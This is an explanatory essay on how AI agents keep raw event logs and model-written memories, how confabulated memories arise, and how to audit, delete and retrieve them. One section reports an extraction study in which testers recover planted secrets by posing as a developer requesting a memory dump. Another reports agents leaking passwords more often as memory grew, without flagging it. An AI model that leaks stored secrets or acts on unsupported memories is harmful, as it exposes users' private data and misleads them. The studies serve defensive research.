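# Raw event records and reconstructed memories in AI agents: how confabulation arises and how to audit for it

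## What an agent records and what it reconstructs

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task step by step. The model reads the situation, picks an action (a web search, a message, a command), reads the result and picks again. Some agents work for the same user or on the same project for weeks, and their history becomes too long for the model to read at once. Their designers therefore give them a memory, which consists of files or a database outside the model. Software copies selected passages from this memory back into the model's input.

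A language model writes much of an agent's memory, rather than copying it from event records. It summarises conversations, draws lessons from failed attempts or builds a profile of the user. These texts make a long history usable, but they can also describe events that never took place. The agent will still act on them, so it matters whether anyone can check them against the original event records.

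### Why the context window is not enough

A language model holds information in its weights and its context window. The weights are numbers set during training, which contain general knowledge and do not change during ordinary use. The context window is the text the model can take in at one time, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Neither retains a conversation from last month, because the conversation did not change the weights and a new session starts with an empty window. The survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) gives these two limits as a reason to store information outside the model.

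Context windows have grown from about 4,000 tokens in early GPT models to more than 200,000, but *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), another survey, concludes that this growth doesn't make external memory obsolete. A long window doesn't persist between sessions, doesn't pick out the relevant day from months of history, and gives an operator no way to delete an item or restrict who may read it. According to the survey, cost also rises with the square of the context length, so doubling the text quadruples the cost. *AgentMemBench* (2026), a benchmark of memory strategies, adds the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models retrieve information less accurately when it is far from both the start and the end of the window. Better models may well reduce the cost and the position effect, but agents will still need persistent memory because a window of any length contains only what some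 program puts into it.

Some techniques called memory work inside the model, for instance by rewriting its internal cache or thinning out its attention. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) classes these as "LLM memory" and reserves "agent memory" for an external store that lasts across tasks and changes with experience. Here we discuss agent memory, which has the practical advantage that a person can open and read it.

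Many systems store some of their raw history and search it. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sharply criticizes model-written memories, but it concedes that raw histories grow without limit and are hard to recombine for new problems, so they eventually have to be compressed.

### Six events and one memory

A *raw trace* is a copy of one event (a message, an action, a tool output or a result) as the system observed it, with its time and source. The *event record*, or "the record", is the log of all raw traces. It is append-only, meaning software adds entries at the end and never edits earlier ones. A *derived memory* is any text or structure that a model writes from raw traces or other derived memories.

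An invented example makes these terms concrete. Priya talks to a personal assistant over five weeks, and the record contains six traces:

| Trace | Date | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | 3 March | Priya | "I might move to Lisbon if the job comes through." |
| e2 | 3 March | Priya | "Berlin winters wear me down." |
| e3 | 10 March | assistant | "How is the planning for your move to Lisbon going?" |
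| e4 | 10 March | Priya | asks only for a dentist |
| e5 | 2 April | Priya | "The Lisbon job fell through." |
| e6 | 9 April | Priya | "I've signed up for Portuguese lessons." |

On 9 April the model writes a derived memory from these traces: "Priya moves to Lisbon in May for a new job because she dislikes Berlin; she has signed up for Portuguese lessons." Weeks later Priya asks whether to renew her lease in Berlin. Software retrieves the memory, and the model answers from it. The whole path is short:

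record → derived memory → answer

Most of what went wrong in this example happened at the first arrow, where the model turned six traces into one sentence. But even a perfect memory would not have guaranteed a good answer. If the memory had been "Priya considered Lisbon in March; the job fell through on 2 April," the search could still have missed it, or the model could have read it and advised Priya to give up the lease anyway. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a paper on detecting when an agent strays from its instructions and persona, argues that well-known memory systems assume, without testing it, that a model will act on a retrieved memory once it is in the context. According to the paper, that assumption fails systematically over long sessions.

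Correct answers are also weak evidence that an agent's memory is accurate. If Priya asks whether she has started learning a language, the agent can answer correctly from the faulty memory of 9 April.

A reconstructed memory can also enter the raw record. The assistant's question in e3 treats the move as settled, a week after Priya had said "might". Suppose the question came from an earlier careless note. It was then recorded as an event, so the words "your move to Lisbon" will be there the next time a model summarises the record, and a checker that only looks for matching words will match them. A raw trace therefore has to include its source, because e3 is evidence only of what the assistant wrote. Priya didn't correct it in e4, but she wanted a dentist, and her silence about the move isn't agreement.

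### What went wrong in the sentence about Priya

The last clause of the memory, about the lessons, accurately paraphrases e6. The rest contains several kinds of error, which are worth distinguishing because each needs a different repair.

"Priya moves to Lisbon" has a basis in e1, but e1 contained a "might" and an "if". The model kept the content and dropped the hedge, an error we call *lost doubt*. "For a new job" would have been the same sort of mistake in March. By 9 April it is *outdated content*, a claim with some support in earlier traces that a later trace, e5, has overturned. The memory also includes nothing from e5, which is an *omission*. An omission is not always a fault, because a summary has to leave something out. A note on Priya's plans can leave out the dentist, but it needs to include the collapse of the job.

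"She dislikes Berlin" is a *distortion* because it has a source, e2, but changes the meaning from disliking the winters to disliking the whole city. Zhang and colleagues make a related distinction between distortion and forgetting. In their experiments, the rewritten memories did not simply fade; they came to contain merged categories, over-general rules and confident but incorrect procedures. Such errors are harder to notice than fading, because someone reading a faded memory can at least see that something is missing.

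No trace supports the remaining parts of the sentence, "in May" and "because". None mentions any month or connects the winters with the move. Priya made the two remarks on the same day, and the model supplied the link. Both parts are *confabulations*, claims that a system stores or states as memories, without intent to deceive, and that no raw trace supports. The "because" is harder to catch, since a reader who looks up each half of the sentence will find something resembling it in the record.

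Someone might object that the "because" is just a sensible guess, and that a memory without guesses would be useless. There is something to this. No trace states that Priya lives in Berlin, yet most people would infer it from e2, and a memory may fairly contain it. A *legitimate inference* goes beyond the wording of the traces while staying within what they make likely, and it keeps its uncertainty visible. "The weather may be part of Lisbon's appeal for her" would pass. So would "she may still be interested in Portugal", given that e6 comes after e5. The sentence of 9 April stored a possible motive as a known one. Where exactly "likely enough" begins is a judgement, and two careful people will sometimes disagree about it. (Designers of memory benchmarks draw up their own categories of error, which overlap with these.)

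### The word "confabulation"

The term "confabulation" comes from neurology and psychiatry, where it refers to false memories that a patient reports sincerely. It typically occurs after brain damage or in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that follows severe vitamin B1 deficiency, often in people with a long history of heavy drinking. A patient who has spent the week in a hospital bed may describe in detail a trip to the office yesterday and believe it happened.

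Applied to a model, "confabulation" still means giving an unsupported account in place of a memory, without intent to deceive. It implies nothing about belief, experience or injury. A model that writes "in May" is producing text that plausibly continues its input, just as it does when it writes something correct. The more common word, "hallucination", is broader and includes false statements unrelated to the agent's past, such as those about chemistry or case law.

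A claim is a confabulation if the record doesn't support it, whether or not it is true. If Priya does move in May, the memory of 9 April was still a confabulation when the model wrote it. If she lied about the job in e5, a memory that repeats e5 and attributes it to her is still faithful to the record.

### What psychology contributes

Psychologists had noticed long before computers that people fill gaps in this way. The Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett published the classic experiments in his 1932 book *Remembering*, whose chapter *Experiments on Remembering* (1995 reissue) describes the method. He gave people a story to read, usually asked them to reproduce it after 15 minutes, and then asked again at longer and longer intervals. Wagoner (2015), in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*, reviews the results for "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American tale that Bartlett chose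 because its logic would puzzle English readers. The largest changes came in the first reproduction, which set the form for the later ones. After that, details dropped out and readers replaced unfamiliar things with familiar ones, such as canoes with boats and seal hunting with fishing. One reader made the story easier to follow by deciding that "Ghosts" must be the name of a clan.

Bartlett explained this with the *schema*, which he saw as an active organisation of past reactions and experience. Here, a schema is a general pattern that a person or model uses to interpret events, such as a user profile, a lesson or a set of categories. "People move for jobs" is a schema that would help produce the sentence about Priya. *Reconstruction* means producing an account of the past from stored pieces and schemas, rather than reading back a stored account. McClelland, in *Memory as a Constructive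 Process*, compares it to assembling a dinosaur from bones that lay near each other, possibly from more than one animal, and filling in the rest from knowledge of similar dinosaurs. The "because" in Priya's memory similarly joins two pieces that were stored near each other but may not belong together.

In another experiment, Bartlett separated what people remembered from what they filled in. He showed 20 people five portraits of military men and later asked about details, including some that weren't in the portrait he was asking about. Wagoner reports that participants sometimes moved a detail from one face to another, but brought in details from outside the series about twice as often.

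Bartlett's story experiment long had a reputation for being impossible to replicate. Bergman and Roediger (1999), in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, followed the original procedure closely, with tests after 15 minutes, a week and, for participants they could still reach, six months. They found the same pattern, in which the share of distorted material grew with the delay and, at long delays, people added propositions that weren't in the story. Human memory is still useful, and Bartlett himself gave examples of impressively accurate recall.

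Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna's fuzzy-trace theory seeks to explain how accurate and false memories can coexist. According to Loterre's terminology entry *fuzzy trace theory*, people store verbatim traces of an event's surface details in parallel with gist traces of its meaning. Some cues favour verbatim retrieval and others favour gist. *Total Recall … Or At Least the Gist*, a Pacific Standard magazine article on the work, reports that verbatim memories generally fade within a day or two while the gist remains. Relying on gist can produce false memories. In a standard laboratory task, people who hear "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream" often recall "sleep", which fits the gist of the list but was not on it.

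A third theory addresses why the brain has two learning systems. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) proposes that the neocortex changes its connections only slightly with each experience, and so learns the structure that many experiences share. Learning a new fact all at once would damage older knowledge. For example, a network that learns in one go that penguins swim and cannot fly starts making mistakes about other birds. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, therefore stores the new episode quickly and replays it over time, mixed with other material, so that the neocortex can learn it gradually. McClelland notes that the theory has gaps and that not all researchers accept it.

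### Where the analogy fails

*The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) maps this onto software, treating the model's weights as its neocortex and an external store as its hippocampus. The comparison helps explain why an agent needs both specific episodes and general knowledge, but the two systems differ in what they can store. An external store can keep an exact copy of an event, while on the 1995 account even the hippocampus receives only a compressed "summary sketch" of an experience. McClelland adds that the brain doesn't keep the traces of different experiences separate. On this view, recall is always construction, because the brain has no original to go back to.

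Software can store e1 verbatim in a log, including its "might" and its "if", alongside whatever a model later writes about it. Consolidation, the merging or rewriting of memories into a more general or compact form, also differs. On this theory, the brain consolidates through many small adjustments, whereas an agent can replace its whole note on Priya in a single call to the model. This makes the agent's written memories more fragile than the neocortex in one respect, but also much easier to check, as long as the traces survive.

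Bartlett could list what his readers had changed only because he still had the printed story. An agent's event record can serve the same purpose, provided that the system wrote it verbatim and nothing has altered it since.

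## Keeping the event record verbatim

Software engineers kept logs of this kind long before anyone built agents. In *event sourcing*, a program stores every change as a separate entry and computes the present state from the entries. Similarly, a bank stores deposits and withdrawals and calculates the balance from them, so a customer who doubts the balance can check the entries. Several agent systems now use this method to record what an agent sees and does.

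### What an entry contains

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, an open-source program that runs agents on such a log. Each entry has an identifier, a type, the content, the person or component that produced it, a timestamp and a pointer to the earlier entry that triggered it. In the case of Priya's assistant, if e3, the question about "your move to Lisbon", had pointed to the careless note behind it, a reader could have seen at once that the words didn't come from Priya.

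An entry for an action also needs to record the outcome. Otherwise, a command to run the tests looks the same whether the tests passed, failed or never started. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenHands, an open-source coding agent whose log has separate entry types for a successful tool result, an error and an action that the user refused. *ESAA* (2026), another log design for coding agents, includes an entry for output that the software rejected.

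A log should contain both the time of the event and the time of writing, because some programs collect messages only at intervals. Both may differ from the time of whatever the message describes. Priya wrote on 2 April that the job had fallen through, but the employer may have turned her down in March. *LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a memory system for coding agents, distinguishes *valid time*, the period in which a value was true, from *recording time*, when the system stored it. The paper's own system treats the two as equal, so it dates "we migrated last Tuesday" to the day of the message. Someone can correct that date later, as long as the raw trace still contains the words "last Tuesday".

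### Why nobody edits an entry

In an append-only log, a correction is a new entry. Entry e5 doesn't replace e1, because Priya did say in March that she might move, and without e1 the assistant's question would be hard to explain.

Islam and colleagues found some evidence that overwriting stored facts leads to errors about the past. They generated histories of coding projects in which facts changed over time, such as the database that a service uses, and asked 93 questions about what had been true at earlier dates. Mem0, an open-source memory system in which a model can overwrite stored facts, answered 27 correctly. LEDGER, which marks an old value as ended but keeps it, answered 69 correctly, and a model that received the whole history answered 74. The systems also extract and search for facts differently, so overwriting isn't the only possible cause of the gap. But another 27 of Mem0's answers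 gave a later value for an earlier date, which is the error that overwriting would produce.

"Append-only" is often only a convention. *ESAA-Conversational* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) presents a log that several coding assistants share so that one can take over from another. The log is an ordinary file on the developer's computer, and anyone who can open it can change it, so dos Santos Filho claims only "operational" auditability for it, not forensic auditability. A *hash chain* would make tampering visible. Each entry includes a short fingerprint computed from the previous entry, so a changed entry no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next one. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, covers designs with signed entries and with Merkle trees, which combine many fingerprints into one value for the whole log. Such protection may be excessive for a personal assistant, but it makes more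 sense where the agent itself can write to the disk or the operator might want to alter the history.

### Derived memories as views

Once the log can't change, a derived memory can be a *view*, which software can discard and rebuild. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that each derived item carry pointers to its raw traces and the versions of the extraction method and schema that produced it. If the designers of Priya's assistant decide that plans need a "cancelled" field, they can add it to the schema and rerun the extraction on e1 to e6.

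Language models complicate this, because the same prompt can produce different text on each run. ActiveGraph logs every model response and, during a replay, reuses the logged response instead of calling the model. Nakajima demonstrates this on an investment-research task with 671 events and 103 model calls, which produces an identical log every time. (He doesn't claim that the design makes agents better at their tasks.)

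However, an exact replay of Priya's history would also reproduce the error "in May". To remove it, someone has to change the prompt and call the model again, and the new reconstruction can contain new errors. Rebuilding from the log still stops errors from passing from one version to the next, because the model starts from the traces each time instead of from its previous summary.

dos Santos Filho keeps the model out of this step altogether. Ordinary code produces the files that list the project's state, decisions and open tasks. Judgement enters only when an agent runs a command to record a decision, which adds an entry with the reasons and the identifiers of the related turns. This makes it clear who concluded what, and from which messages. Still, such an entry is a derived memory even though it sits in the log, and an auditor who treated it as a raw trace would be checking one model's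 conclusion against another's.

### OpenHands in detail

In OpenHands, the model proposes a tool call, and software checks its format and writes an action entry. The tool runs, and the software writes an observation entry with the result. The software saves each entry as its own file, with an identifier, a time and a source, and never modifies it. A separate small file contains the settings that change, such as whether the agent is running or paused. After a crash, the program loads the settings, replays the entries and continues from the last one it processed.

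When the history grows too long for the context window, a component called the condenser has a model summarise older events. OpenHands adds the summary to the log as a new entry and records which events it replaces. Before each call to the model, the software substitutes the summary for those events in the input but leaves the original files in place. The model therefore works from a derived memory, while a person can compare the summary with the events it replaced. Wang and colleagues designed this for reliability and don't test whether the summaries are faithful, but the log contains the data needed for such a test.

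A test of the overhead passed 39,870 events from 433 coding conversations through the storage code. Writing an event took a median of 0.2 milliseconds, while a call to a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds. Replaying the longest conversation, which had 358 events, took 19 milliseconds. The median conversation took up 380 kilobytes.

### What "raw" leaves out

Even a verbatim log leaves things out. A robot's camera that takes one picture a second misses whatever happens between pictures, and a program that keeps the first hundred lines of a tool's output may cut off an error message on line 300. Dos Santos Filho's log contains only the visible conversation, without tool calls or their outputs. If an assistant writes "all tests pass", the log has that sentence but not the test run. In its case study, *ESAA* reduced fifteen event types to five, on the grounds that a reader can infer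 the missing ones from the rest. That shortens the log, but an inferred event is weaker evidence than a logged one. OpenHands also departs from a verbatim copy, with good reason, by replacing passwords and other secrets in tool outputs with a fixed mask.

Sometimes a model interprets an event before anything reaches the log. If Priya speaks to her assistant, a speech recogniser turns the sound into text and could drop the "might" in e1 before any summary exists. The recording is then the raw trace, and the transcript is a derived memory. The same is true of a picture and the caption a model writes for it. The memory stream of Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation in which language models play characters, also consists of short sentences about what happened. Designers can't always keep the recording or the picture, but they can at least label the text as a model's description.

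An agent's explanation of its own action needs similar care. OpenHands logs the model's stated reasoning with each tool call. The log accurately records what the model wrote, but it is weaker evidence of why the model acted.

As with e3, a logged statement proves only that someone made it. *Eywa* (Joshi, 2026) describes a memory system that stores source evidence before a model derives any facts from it, but the system doesn't check whether what a user says is true.

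A log can still help by showing which source to prefer. LEDGER ranks user messages, tool results and code changes highest, documents below them, and the assistant's own messages last. An assistant message can never set or change a stored fact, so e3 would have had no effect on Priya's profile. Islam and colleagues tested LEDGER on 67 questions where a document or the assistant had contradicted a more trusted source. It answered 62 correctly, while a model that read the whole history answered 31, even though the history contained the correct value. Because Islam and colleagues wrote both the ranking and the test, the results show that fixed rules enforce a ranking better than the model did, but don't show that the ranking is right. They acknowledge that under their rules a correct new document can't override an outdated statement from the user.

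### Storage is cheap, rereading is not

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 turns a day, averaging 500 tokens each. At about four bytes per token of English text, the log grows by 500,000 tokens, or about 2 megabytes, a day. In a year that adds up to 182.5 million tokens, or about 730 megabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

Real logs are somewhat larger because they include labels, tool definitions and long outputs. The longest conversation Wang and colleagues measured had 358 events and took up 3.4 megabytes, or about 9.5 kilobytes per event. At that rate, 1,000 events a day would come to roughly 3.5 gigabytes a year, which is still a trivial amount, though video would take up much more.

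The main expense is reading the log. A context window of a million tokens would hold two days of it, so a model would have to fill the window 183 times to read the whole year. On LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories, Islam and colleagues found that sending the full history to GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, took 108,447 tokens and cost 4.35 cents per question. At the same rate, the year's log would cost about $73 per question, if any window could hold it. Islam and colleagues counted all input at full price, and providers often charge less for text that a model has recently processed, but reading the log would still be expensive with a discount.

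LEDGER's version with a search over raw turns sent 1,087 tokens per question, with about the same accuracy on this sample. Extracting facts from the history cost 4.95 cents once, and finding the relevant facts and answering cost 0.21 cents per question. Rereading everything was slightly cheaper for one question, but the derived memory was cheaper from the second question on. Derived memories can therefore save money, but the log is still worth keeping because storing it costs almost nothing and a program can look up single entries when it needs them.

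### What a stored detail can leak

The better argument against keeping everything is privacy. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that raw traces may contain passwords, personal information and proprietary code. Dos Santos Filho warns that a developer could accidentally publish the log along with the project's code, and his system has no tool for removing sensitive passages.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, measured how much an outsider can extract by talking to an agent. They took 500 chat histories from LongMemEval and planted three random strings in each, in sentences such as "my private session token is" followed by the string. They then tried to get the strings back by asking for them, by asking what the agent remembered about the user, and by posing as a developer who wanted a memory dump. They compared three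 ways of storing the conversations:

| Stored in memory | Gemma 3 12B: questions about the user answered | Gemma 3 12B: strings extracted | GPT-4o-mini: questions about the user answered | GPT-4o-mini: strings extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the user's messages, verbatim | 57% | 73% | 59% | 70% |
| key facts about the user | 52% | 29% | 54% | 28% |
| one sentence per session | 50% | 27% | 52% | 2% |

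Storing key facts reduced extraction by about 60% and useful answers by around five percentage points. With verbatim storage, giving Gemma six passages per question instead of one raised correct answers from 46% to 66% and extraction from 47% to about 90%.

The 60% figure applies to things like passwords and is probably too optimistic for most secrets. A model that extracts key personal facts is unlikely to keep a random string, but a diagnosis or a debt is itself a key fact and would stay in the summary. Chen and colleagues concede that real deletion requests concern meaningful facts that can remain in a paraphrase, which their test for exact strings would miss.

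### Deleting from a log that nobody edits

The append-only rule conflicts with a user's request that an assistant forget something. European data protection law includes a right to erasure, so a policy of never editing the log is not a sufficient reason to refuse. Joshi resolves the conflict by treating evidence as immutable but deletable, which means that a user can have an entry removed but no program may reword it.

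Deleting an entry can leave its content in memories written from it. If Priya asks the assistant to forget the Lisbon job and software deletes e1 and e5, the memory of 9 April still contains "for a new job". Chen and colleagues tested this on 50 histories. When they deleted only the raw text, the attacker still recovered the string from the key-fact summaries in 21% of cases with Gemma and 22% with GPT-4o-mini, about as often as with no deletion. Three remedies each reduced the rate to zero: summarising again from the cleaned text, deleting the affected passages in both layers, or replacing the string everywhere with a redaction mark. With only 50 histories, the true rate could still be a few per cent. But it seems safe to conclude that deletion has to cover the summaries too, because deleting the raw text doesn't change them.

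Deletion thus has to follow the provenance pointers backwards, from the raw trace to every summary, profile, search index, cache entry and graph edge that used it. Pointers are never complete, so Islam and colleagues add a cruder search. When a user deletes a fact, LEDGER erases its current and past values, then removes every raw turn that mentions an erased value or names the deleted item. It also removes any assistant or tool message that names the thing the request was about. A search like this would catch e3. With LEDGER, none of the 512 test questions brought a deleted value back into the model's input. With a baseline that gave the model the full history, 46 did, but that baseline was bound to fail because it couldn't act on a request that only described the fact. Islam and colleagues didn't measure how much useful material the broad search removes. Their deletion also doesn't reach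 older backups, cached responses or run logs. Deleted facts could likewise remain in ActiveGraph's stored model responses.

LEDGER leaves a *tombstone*, a marker that records the deletion but not the deleted content. This also helps auditors, because if e2 disappeared without a trace, "she dislikes Berlin" would look like a confabulation even though its source once existed. A hash chain must allow for deletion too, because removing an entry breaks it. One solution is to chain only the fingerprints and store the content separately, where software can delete it.

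### Whether accumulated memory makes agents less safe

An agent may also behave worse simply because it has more to draw on. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect without any attacker in *Remembering More, Risking More*. They ran an agent through a mailbox from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Violations accumulated with or without memory as the emails grew more sensitive, so they could not have isolated the effect of memory by simply counting mistakes over time.

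The researchers gave AI office assistants up to about 4,000 invented interactions at a medical practice or a university registrar. They froze the memory every 200 interactions and put the same 40 requests to each frozen copy. They counted a violation, such as revealing another patient's details, only if the response with memory was unsafe, the response to the same request without memory was safe, and the unsafe content matched something the agent had retrieved. A language model judged the responses and agreed with human annotators in about 91% of 855 cases.

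Violations became more frequent as the memory grew. Of the eight memory designs, those that searched widely through old material reached rates of about 0.3 to 0.5, while one that favoured recent messages often stayed between 0.1 and 0.2. The rise persisted when the researchers shuffled the order of the interactions, which suggests the amount of content was the main cause. These rates don't measure how often deployed assistants fail, because the researchers picked requests on which at least one design had failed in a pilot. Randomly chosen requests showed the same trend at lower rates.

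They found a similar trend in OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms where an agent works directly on the user's computer. Before each of 20 programming tasks, they filled the agent's memory with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated notes. In all seven combinations of model and platform, the agents exposed passwords more often as the notes grew, and no agent flagged the problem. With 20 tasks, however, a difference of 0.1 in the exposure rate is only two tasks.

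This is compatible with keeping a verbatim log, because the added risk in these experiments came from what reached the model's input, and a log can be stored on disk without reaching it. One of the paper's own examples also supports keeping one. Two emails stated that one employee would receive £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000. A model summarised them as a range for "European staff", and the assistant then promised a third employee £20,000, although no email contained that promise. Designs that often retrieved summaries tended to have more violations than those that retrieved verbatim text.

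### Keeping less, or showing less

Al-Tawaha and colleagues propose a monitor that runs between retrieval and response, comparing the people and details in a request with those in the retrieved passages. If these seem mismatched, software can remove the passages, have the model answer without memory, or pass the request on for verification. The monitor caught 97% of violations in the medical setting and 98% in the university one. Judging from the combined scores in the paper, roughly half of its alarms were false in the medical setting, and a larger share in the university one. That is tolerable if an alarm only removes a passage, but less so if a person has to review each alarm.

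Alqithami (2025), in *Forgetful but Faithful*, argues for keeping less. His system, MaRS, gives each memory a type, a source, a privacy rating and a size in tokens. When the total size exceeds a budget, the system deletes or compresses memories. He compares six policies, including deleting the oldest memories, those unused for longest, or random ones. A hybrid policy first removes stale items, then summarises clusters of similar episodes, and finally discards whatever offers the least value per token, with a penalty for sensitive content. In 300 simulated runs with five budgets, the hybrid scored highest, at about 0.911 on a scale that combines coherence, completed goals, correct recall of social facts, privacy and cost.

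That score doesn't show whether an agent can safely discard its raw traces. Alqithami chose the weights himself, and none of the five measures checks whether a summary is faithful to the episodes behind it. An agent that kept repeating the same false story could do well on coherence. MaRS does link each summary to its sources, but if it later deletes a source to stay within its budget, the link shows only that the source once existed.

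Access control avoids this loss. MaRS can exclude sensitive memories from retrieval unless the user consents. The same rule could apply to a whole event record, so that the agent works from a small selection and only the user or an audit program can open the rest. Access control does not protect a stolen copy of the file, so an operator who stores medical or financial conversations still has good reason to set an expiry date. Memories derived from those traces should expire with them, because otherwise the agent would keep acting on claims that nobody can check.

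## Reflection and the weighting of events in Generative Agents

A model can read only a small part of a log at a time, even if the log is complete, so some rule has to pick the entries. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known rule of this kind in *Generative Agents*. They built Smallville, a simulated town whose 25 characters make plans, chat and spread news. The language model gpt-3.5-turbo generates everything the characters do and say, so "Klaus thinks" is shorthand for text that the model wrote for the character Klaus.

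The model also draws general conclusions about the characters' lives, and the software stores these *reflections* alongside the events. Because the rule ranks both together, a conclusion can displace the events it was based on, even though their records remain unchanged. Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko (2026), in *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, a comparison of memory systems for research agents, write that most retrieval-based memories still use the Generative Agents scoring scheme.

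### The memory stream

Each character has a *memory stream*, a list of entries. Each entry has a description in plain English and the times it was created and last retrieved. As the game runs, a server sends each character information about what is happening within its visual range, and the software adds observations such as "The refrigerator is empty" to the stream.

Some entries in the memory stream don't record events. The designers wrote a paragraph about each character, which the software splits at the semicolons, storing each piece as a memory. John Lin, the town's pharmacist, starts out with a memory that he finds his neighbour Sam Moore kind, before Sam has done anything. The software also stores plans in the stream, so an entry may describe an afternoon of reading that never took place. An auditor would have to separate the observations from everything else before using the stream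 as evidence.

Sheverev and colleagues call the stream an append-only log. This is accurate for the descriptions, which the design never rewrites. But each retrieval overwrites an entry's time of last retrieval, and this time affects which entries the model reads next.

### How the software scores an entry

The first of the score's three parts is *importance*. When the software adds an entry, it asks the model to rate the entry's likely "poignancy" from 1, for something like brushing teeth, to 10, for something like a break-up or a college acceptance. Cleaning a room received a 2, and asking a crush out received an 8.

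Each entry gets a poignancy rating only once, when it is recorded and nobody can know what will matter later. An entry about a character's mild stomach ache will probably get a low rating and keep it even if the character ends up in hospital. Poignancy also doesn't depend on truth, so a dramatic falsehood would get a high rating.

*Recency* depends on the number of game hours *h* since the software last retrieved the entry:

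recency = 0.995^*h*

This gives about 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week.

*Relevance* measures how close an entry is in meaning to the current situation. The model converts the entry and a description of the situation into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The software treats each list as a direction in space and computes the cosine of the angle between the two, which is higher for more similar texts.

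The software then rescales each part to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting the lowest value among the entries and dividing by the difference between the highest and the lowest. Finally, it adds the three parts, each with a weight of 1:

score = recency + importance + relevance

It puts the highest-scoring entries into the prompt until the context window is full.

Rescaling makes an entry's recency depend on how long the stalest entry in the stream has gone without retrieval. Suppose the software last retrieved an entry a day ago, giving it a value of 0.89 before rescaling, and has just retrieved the freshest entry. The day-old entry's recency becomes 0.47 if the stalest entry has gone two days without retrieval, and 0.80 if it has gone a week. The same one-day gap therefore lowers an entry's score less in a longer history, so a designer can't predict from the figure of 0.995 alone how quickly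 memories will drop out of use.

### From 100 entries to an insight

Park and colleagues added reflection because observations alone led to shallow answers. When a user asked Klaus Mueller, a sociology student, which acquaintance he would spend an hour with, the version without reflections chose Wolfgang. Wolfgang lived in the same dormitory and appeared in more of Klaus's observations than anyone else, but the two only ever passed each other. With reflections, Klaus chose Maria, who also spent her days on research. Their shared interest linked many observations, so a search for single entries would have had trouble finding it.

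The model reflects whenever the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150. It would take 19 events rated 8 to pass this threshold, or 76 events rated 2, so eventful days produce more conclusions. In practice, the characters reflected two or three times a day. The procedure has four steps:

1. The software gives the model the 100 latest entries and asks for the three most salient high-level questions that they could answer.
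2. It uses each question as a search query and retrieves matching entries, which may include earlier reflections.
3. It numbers these entries and asks the model for five high-level insights, each followed by the numbers of the entries it rests on.
4. It stores each insight as a new entry, with pointers to the entries that the model cited.

One of the resulting insights was that Klaus "is dedicated to his research on gentrification", with references to statements 1, 2, 8 and 15. These references are provenance pointers, which let anyone check the insight against the four statements. They don't guarantee that the insight is sound, because the procedure doesn't check whether the cited statements support it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* points out that even statements that support an insight may be a lopsided selection.

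Feng, Feng and Qin (2023), in *The Role of Summarization in Generative Agents*, interpret reflection as two successive summaries. The model first condenses 100 entries into three questions, then condenses the retrieved entries into insights with citations. They ran no experiments, but their interpretation helps locate possible errors. The first summary determines the topic of the second. For example, one of the model's questions was "What topic is Klaus Mueller passionate about?", which presupposes that he is passionate about something. A search with that question will tend to return entries that sound like answers, and may well miss contrary evidence, such as an entry in which Klaus yawns over his notes.

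The second prompt has a different weakness: it calls for five insights even if the entries support only two. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), which describes a memory that links lessons to evidence, has a more careful prompt for failed attempts. It sets a maximum of three insights, so the model can return fewer. The paper's format for an insight also includes a field for when the insight does not apply, so its conditions can be recorded with it.

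### Reflections that rest on reflections

Park and colleagues explain that one of the numbered statements about Klaus, "Klaus Mueller enjoys reading a book on gentrification", is itself an earlier reflection. In another of their examples, an observation records Klaus reading such a book but doesn't mention enjoyment. If the reflection came from observations like that one, the model added the enjoyment. It was probably a reasonable guess, but the insight about Klaus's dedication cites this statement as evidence in the same way as the things Klaus did.

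Over time this produces *reflection trees*, with observations as the leaves and increasingly abstract insights above them. To check an insight near the top, an auditor has to follow the pointers down to the observations, because a cited entry may be just another conclusion. Counting citations can also overstate the evidence, since an insight that cites both an observation and a reflection drawn from that observation has only one piece of evidence.

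### How a conclusion can outrank its evidence

Suppose Klaus borrows another book on gentrification and returns it after ten minutes. Later someone asks him whether he liked it. The software compares two entries, with these invented scores after rescaling:

| Entry | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation: "Klaus returns the book on gentrification after ten minutes" | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
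| Reflection: "Klaus is passionate about research on gentrification" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

The observation is more relevant to the question, but the reflection scores a full point higher. If the prompt has room for only one, it will include the reflection that Klaus is passionate about the subject, and the model will probably answer that he liked the book. The stream still contains the observation, word for word. A designer who changed only the relevance weight would have to raise it above 11 to rank the observation first.

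This is a problem only when space is short, since a prompt with room for both entries lets the model compare them. But space becomes scarcer as the stream grows. Reflections may also tend to get higher importance ratings, because a statement about someone's passion sounds weightier than one about a returned book. Park and colleagues don't report the ratings that reflections received, so this is a guess.

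Retrieval then widens the gap. The software measures a memory's recency from the last time it retrieved that memory. If it retrieves the reflection once a day, the reflection's recency before rescaling never falls below 0.89, while that of an observation it hasn't retrieved for a week falls to 0.43. The lower value makes the software less likely to retrieve the observation, and the value keeps falling until it does. A designer could break this loop by measuring recency from when the event happened, but old memories that remain useful would then fade too.

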